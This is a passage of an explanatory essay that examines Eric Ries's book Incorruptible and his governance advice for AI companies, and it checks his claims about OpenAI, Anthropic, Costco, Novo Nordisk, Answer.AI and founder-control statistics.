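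The committee's power to halt a release may be the most useful improvement since 2023. If its members decide that a new model is too dangerous to sell, they can block it without dismissing anyone, so employees have less reason to walk out, and Altman keeps his job while the company fixes the problem. But if the complaint is again that the chief executive misleads his directors, halting a release won't help. Someone would have to remove him, and the employees and investors who brought him back in 2023 still have large stakes in the company.

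OpenAI's second tier also survived in a way that Ries's argument wouldn't lead readers to expect. He urges founders to write protections into their charters before investors arrive. OpenAI had put a nonprofit in control from the start, but its own leaders later proposed to end that control, and two public officials with authority over charities helped prevent it. California's supervision continues. Bracy and Aguilar report that the state's attorney general, responding to a records request, confirmed that his office was still investigating OpenAI. Anthropic's trust depends on shareholders to enforce its terms, so it lacks this kind of outside protector.

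Ries has said little about the new arrangement. On Lenny's Podcast on 10 May 2026, he listed the nonprofit as OpenAI's mission guardian, his term for the person or body responsible for keeping a company to its mission. He added, according to the Lenny's Newsletter transcript, "although now they've converted to a public benefit corp structure". Listeners could take this to mean that the conversion replaced the Foundation, but the Foundation still appoints the board. In discussing OpenAI, he didn't mention the attorneys general's conditions or the safety committee. He warned that OpenAI is "a really hard case study to learn from" because its story is so bizarre.

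### Altman, Musk and the question of character

Gupta asked Ries whether Altman was a bad chief executive or a man trapped in a bad structure. Ries declined to blame Altman, who he said had been "nothing but lovely" to him and had acted with integrity in all their dealings. He thinks that focusing on Altman as a person hides structural problems that every AI company has to fix. He would rather discuss who should have insight into these companies and who should control them than "Sam v. Elon".

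That phrase refers to Altman's feud with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Ries is right that replacing Altman would not change the Foundation's overlapping boards or OpenAI's dependence on its investors. But he doesn't reason the same way about Anthropic, whose courage he attributes partly to Dario Amodei's character. If Amodei's character can help explain why Anthropic keeps its promises, Altman's can help explain why OpenAI's directors stopped trusting what he told them. Ries's good experience of Altman doesn't answer Toner's specific charges, because Ries never had to supervise him.

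## Incorruptible and its advice to AI companies, 2026

In *Incorruptible*, Ries argues that legal protection isn't enough, because the people inside a company must also believe in its purpose. The book is for all founders, but he has presented it to AI founders in particular. *How Is Incorruptible Going?* (2026), a website promoting the book, lists an August talk on "AI companies that do not lose themselves on the way up" and a September session at The AI Conference in San Francisco.

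### How financial gravity works

Ries says he has asked people at every level of large companies why they make short-sighted decisions. In Info-Tech's *The AI Delusion*, he said that managers blame the finance chief, who blames the chief executive, who blames the board, which blames the investors. The investors tell him they don't want such decisions either.

Ries attributes this to people adapting, often without noticing, to what they imagine someone richer or more powerful will want. He keeps hearing people at newly listed companies say that "the market might not like that", though nobody has asked an investor. Investors are under pressure too, because each expects the others to squeeze the company and sell, and so tries to do so first.

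A small compromise then becomes permanent. If a company raises its prices and gets away with it, the extra profit goes into the next forecast, and managers have to produce it again. This explains how a company can drift without anyone intending it to. The explanation is hard to test, though, because imagined pressure leaves no written record, and almost any bad decision by a listed company could be blamed on it.

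Ries divides governance into four dimensions, running roughly from easy to hard:

- Compliance means obeying the law and preventing self-dealing. He thinks most boards attend to little else.
- Purpose is what the company exists to do, as its charter defines it.
- Coherence means that the staff, the products and the sources of revenue all serve that purpose.
- Integrity is the ability to keep a promise when outsiders push the company to break it.

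An AI company that promised to protect its users' wellbeing but earned more the longer they chatted would fail on coherence, no matter how good its charter was. If its investors could replace the board at will, it would also fail on integrity.

### Costco's hot dog and Johnson & Johnson's credo

Ries sums this up as "ethos plus integrity equals incorruptible" in The Full Ratchet's *The Hyper-Scaler CEO Whisperer and Founder of the Lean Startup Movement*. His model of success is Costco, and he begins its story with an earlier discount chain, FedMart. Its founder, Sol Price, was a lawyer who thought he owed his customers the loyalty he had owed his clients. When a competitor undercut him, he put up signs telling shoppers to go there instead. New investors bought 51% of FedMart, fired Price in 1975 and ran the chain into liquidation within seven years.

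Jim Sinegal started at FedMart as a stock boy and later co-founded Costco with what Ries calls a "governance fortress" of legal protections. Costco still caps its margins at about 14%, and it has sold a hot dog and drink for $1.50 for 40 years.

Too much changed at once for the contrast to be the natural experiment Ries calls it. FedMart lost its founder, Price, as well as his principles, and his next company, which later merged with Sinegal's, was a members-only warehouse rather than an ordinary discount store. Costco also has no trust or foundation above its board, which is the device Ries recommends to AI companies. Its shareholders may protect it as much as its legal defences do. Ries says about 98% of the votes supported the company when an activist forced a vote on its diversity programmes.

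Ries uses Johnson & Johnson as his example of an ethos that nobody had the power to enforce. Robert Wood Johnson II, who took control in 1932, wrote a credo that put patients, doctors and nurses first and shareholders last. He had it carved into eight-foot blocks of limestone at headquarters, and he fired his son for violating it. After Johnson died, Ries says, the company went from scandal to scandal. Ries accuses it of covering up asbestos in its baby powder, though Johnson & Johnson denies that the powder contained any.

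Ries says the people who hid the danger worked inside the company and walked past the credo every day. He also says most corporate collapses start from within. Trustees could have helped only if they had found out about the danger, and a structure designed to resist pressure from investors doesn't give trustees better information.

### Novo Nordisk's veto

Ries's best example of a mission lock vehicle is the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In the 1920s, Marie Krogh, a doctor with diabetes, heard about the discovery of insulin while touring North America with her husband August, a Nobel laureate. They wanted to make insulin in Denmark but feared that a later owner would charge desperate patients any price, so they put a nonprofit in control of the company. Novo Nordisk's shares now trade publicly, but the foundation holds most of the votes.

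In the early 2000s, according to Ries, Novo Nordisk's directors negotiated a merger worth about $20 billion and needed only the foundation's consent. The trustees asked what the merger was for. Their charter let them approve a sale only if the company's survival depended on it, and the company was growing by about 20% a year. After listening to the bankers at a second meeting, they refused the merger. The company kept its research programme, which led to Ozempic and related drugs, and its market value later peaked at about $650 billion.

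The trustees succeeded because they were different people from the directors, had one narrow question to answer and could block the deal without dismissing anyone. Ries also credits them with creating more than $500 billion for shareholders, but that is hindsight, since he admits that, as far as he knows, they had never heard of the drugs. His figure also uses the peak share price, and the shares had lost more than half that value by the end of 2025.

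That November, after a disagreement, the foundation replaced the company's chair and most of its independent directors, and the foundation's own chair also became chair of the company's board. The foundation clearly has real power, but the two bodies Ries admires for being separate now have the same leader. He would have reason to criticise the same overlap at OpenAI.

### What a founder should do first

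Ries advises founders to start with the charter and convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC) before taking any investment. His cautionary example is Silicon Valley Bank, which advertised a mission of helping innovative companies while its charter allowed any lawful act. He blames this gap for the risky bets on interest rates that ruined the bank in 2023. The link is loose, since a commitment to innovators in the charter would have given the directors no guidance on how many long-term bonds to buy.

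The founder then names a mission guardian, who can be the founder at first. Ries also wants directors to swear an oath to the mission, modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

Ries advises founders to reserve a place for a separate body of trustees immediately, even if they set it up later. In a June 2026 talk at SOSV, a venture capital firm, he suggested a clause that sets aside, say, 10% of future shares for a nonprofit or trust that doesn't exist yet. He said nobody will object because it is "ten percent of nothing", according to Amandi's summary of the talk in *Governance in the Age of AI*.

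If the trustees held ten percent of the ordinary shares, the other shareholders could still outvote them. Anthropic's trust has almost no economic stake but elects most of the board. A founder who wants that kind of protection has to reserve the right to choose directors, and investors have much more reason to resist that than to resist giving up ten percent of the shares.

Ries insists that founders protect the company's mission early because "it's always too early until it's too late". Lawyers tell founders at incorporation that they can wait. New directors repeat the advice after the first big funding round, and then the bankers preparing the stock market listing say the moment has passed. SOSV's Po Bronson, playing the sceptic, asked whether investors could simply fire a founder who put the mission first. According to Snappr News' *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis* (2026),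 Ries conceded the risk but said it is why the protections must exist before the pressure arrives.

Nick Moran, the venture investor who hosts The Full Ratchet, warned that some investors would turn down a company just for being a PBC. Ries answered that he had almost never seen a deal fall through because of it, since most investors don't care enough. This should reassure founders, but it suggests that investors don't expect PBC status to hurt them much. Ries accepts that a founder who is desperate for money may have to give up some protections, but he thinks it is still better to have tried.

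### Answer.AI, where the structure is one man

Ries had the chance to apply this advice at Answer.AI, the lab he and Jeremy Howard launched in December 2023 with $10 million from the venture firm Decibel. Answer.AI builds practical products on existing AI models and doesn't try to develop artificial general intelligence.

Answer.AI became a PBC whose charter commits it to increasing society's understanding of the benefits and risks of AI through research, teaching and discussion, and to developing useful applications that "could be ethical and beneficial". Ries told Gupta in *How to build a company that can’t be corrupted* that he and Howard made the wording exhaustive because they feared someone would misinterpret it. The wording is so broad that a future board would struggle to find an AI product it ruled out, since almost any product "could be" beneficial.

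Ries says that he and Howard are the mission guardians, but they gave Howard the voting power and control of the board. At the launch, Howard wrote that Ries had helped him ensure that the company would "always reflect my vision". Ries defends giving Howard control by arguing that a research lab expresses its founder's agenda, so anyone who doesn't trust the founder shouldn't invest. Recruits wanted to know how the company would use their work, and most of them accepted "trust Jeremy" as an answer. Ries says the company will add trustees as it grows but hasn't needed them yet.

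By Ries's standard, this is only half a solution. It protects against outsiders, because investors cannot remove Howard as they removed Price and other founders. It offers no protection if Howard changes his mind, falls ill or dies, which is how Johnson & Johnson's credo lost its enforcer. Ries also says Anthropic's founders avoided giving Dario Amodei controlling shares because they thought it dangerous to centralise control.

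The delay is harder to defend than the choice of founder. Ries tells other companies that they lose their chance by waiting until "later". He also says that Howard wants to cap Answer.AI at 12 employees, so if the company is waiting to grow before it appoints trustees, it may never appoint them. The stakes are lower than at Anthropic or OpenAI because Answer.AI is small and isn't building the most powerful models. But appointing two or three outside trustees now would have little downside, and Howard could still set the research agenda.

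Investors have their own reason to hesitate over founder control. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2015), an analysis of more than 6,000 private companies, found significantly lower valuations where founders had kept control of the board, the chief executive's job or both. This suggests that keeping control can greatly reduce a company's valuation, but it doesn't prove that control caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies may trade control for larger investments.

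### Ries's numbers

Ries's figure that 20% of founders are still in charge three years after their companies go public comes from *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020). Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the paper, is also the critic of mission directors.

Broughman and Fried studied 652 American companies that received their first venture capital between 1990 and 2012 and later went public. A founder was chief executive of 41% of them at flotation and of 21% three years later. Of the 269 founders in charge at flotation, 138 were still there three years later, just over half, so SaaS Club's summary of Ries's claim, that only 20% of founder chief executives still have the job, is wrong. Many of the others had run companies that left the stock market, for example through a takeover or bankruptcy. Only about 60 gave up the job while their company was still listed,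 and some of them may have wanted to leave.

The bigger change came before the companies went public, by which time 59% had a chief executive who wasn't a founder. This is stronger evidence for Ries's advice to start early than his stories about founders ousted from listed companies.

He also says that foundation-owned companies are six times as likely as conventional ones to reach their fiftieth year (60% against 10%). The likely source is Danish research. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less. At SOSV the claim became an average longevity "five times higher", a different statistic that doesn't follow from the first.

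Survival is a poor measure of whether a company kept its purpose. Thomsen and colleagues define an industrial foundation as one whose most important goal is to preserve a business, so survival is close to what its founders asked for. A company that nobody can buy also can't disappear in a takeover, and founders may choose this structure for companies that are already healthy. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added a missing acknowledgement that the research had received grants from nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's. The grants don't make the findings wrong, but readers should have known about them.

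Ries's third figure is that $10,000 invested in Costco when it went public in 1985 would now be worth $8.7 million, compared with $151,000 if invested in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. His figure for the index is too low. The S&P 500 rose from about 210 at the end of 1985 to above 6,000 in late 2025, so the investment would have grown to roughly $300,000 even without dividends. Costco still did far better, but one company's share price can't show that its governance was the cause.

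### Cases chosen for how they ended

Ries chose Costco and Novo Nordisk because they prospered, and FedMart because it collapsed. A fair test would start with every company that adopted similar protections and count how many failed or lost their purpose. Ben & Jerry's would count against him, as would Twilio's departure from the stock exchange he founded.

Ries answers that a case study illustrates a specific point and isn't a verdict on the whole company. He also told Gupta that copying Costco's features would "absolutely not" make a company incorruptible. On this view, the Novo Nordisk story shows how a veto works but isn't a basis for predicting what will happen at the next company to adopt one. That is a reasonable use of examples, but Ries also makes the stronger claim that the evidence shows purpose-driven companies outperform, and on his website for the book he promises "the blueprint"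 for companies that endure.

Ries addresses one serious objection to this claim, that competition should have filled the economy with purpose-driven companies if they really do better. He replies that the market doesn't reward value creation, because investors can profit by taking over a trusted company and exploiting its customers' trust. This would explain why good companies are rare. It also means that the ones that survive are the ones that avoided such takeovers, so their success is weak evidence about a new founder's chances.

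Much of the book's praise comes from people close to Ries. Steve Blank, who helped create the Lean Startup movement with Ries, predicts in a review also titled *Incorruptible* (2026) that the book will rebuild the corporate and startup world after the next financial crash.

### Which AI companies are still PBCs

The alignment problem is the task of making AI act on human values. Ries also asks "who aligns the aligners", because he expects a company's values to shape its products. He found some hope at a conference at the Vatican in 2025, when he realised that none of the AI companies on his panel had standard governance.

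Non-standard governance can mean very different things. Amandi lists Google, Meta, Cohere and Palantir alongside Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with alternative oversight or voting power. At Google and Meta, this mainly means extra votes for the founders, which protect whatever the founders want, whether or not it benefits the public.

Ries also told The Full Ratchet that all the major AI labs started as PBCs. Anthropic did, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit and became a PBC only in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to ordinary companies. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which isn't a PBC. Of these developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI are now PBCs, and each has a separate body that appoints directors.

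A founder who takes only the first step of Ries's advice makes a promise that the company's owners can later cancel, as xAI's example shows.

### A share of AI for everyone

Ries told Gupta that the public should own part of AI's gains through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. He sees a parallel with oil because AI companies also draw on a common resource, the writing and other work that people have produced.

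He would also replace the fight over copyright with compulsory licensing. AI companies could train on everything but would have to share some of their profits with the people whose work they used. A similar American rule already lets anyone record a published song if they pay the songwriter a set fee. Ries has an interest here too, because his books are in the training data. He also wants "shared governance", but he didn't tell Gupta who would vote, what they would decide or how large the public's share should be.

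Ries proposed an AI bill of rights in comments to Info-Tech, including privacy in conversations with chatbots and freedom from manipulation that leads to addiction. He would first seek agreement on what people are entitled to, then ask AI companies to adopt the bill voluntarily. He deliberately left regulation out of *Incorruptible* because he wanted to write about what organisations ought to want rather than what the law should allow.

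Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, drew a different lesson from that experience. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, they argued that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit and that governments must regulate them. A good charter binds only the company that adopts it, so if a careful company delays a dangerous model, a less careful competitor can still release one.

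Ries prefers to let each organisation declare which part of human flourishing it serves and then face the competitive consequences, though he admits that companies do not compete on equal terms today. Competition can punish a shop that cheats its customers, but it works much less well when an AI system harms people who never bought anything from its maker.

Ries's larger proposals also need governments. Only a legislature can impose a compulsory licence, and a public fund needs either a law or a treaty-like agreement that commits the companies to pay into it. Company design still matters under regulation, because officials depend on people inside a company to report problems honestly. The attorneys general had authority over the stated purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, but no public official has that authority over a public benefit corporation such as Answer.AI.
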